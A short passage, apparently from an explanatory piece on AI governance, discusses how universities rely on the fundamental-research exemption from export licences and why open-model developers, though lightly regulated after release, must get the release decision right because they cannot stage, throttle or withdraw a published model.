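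Universities avoid most licences through the exemption for fundamental research. But hundreds of laboratories make their own arrangements, and a single professor can lose the exemption or overlook its limits without the university knowing.

Developers of open models have the lightest burden after release, because they have no weights to guard and no customers to identify. They are also outside the White House framework and, once they have published, largely outside the export rules, though the EU's duties still apply to their largest models. But they have to get the decision to release right the first time, because they can't release the model to a few partners first, slow down a suspicious user or withdraw the model when someone finds a dangerous use for it.
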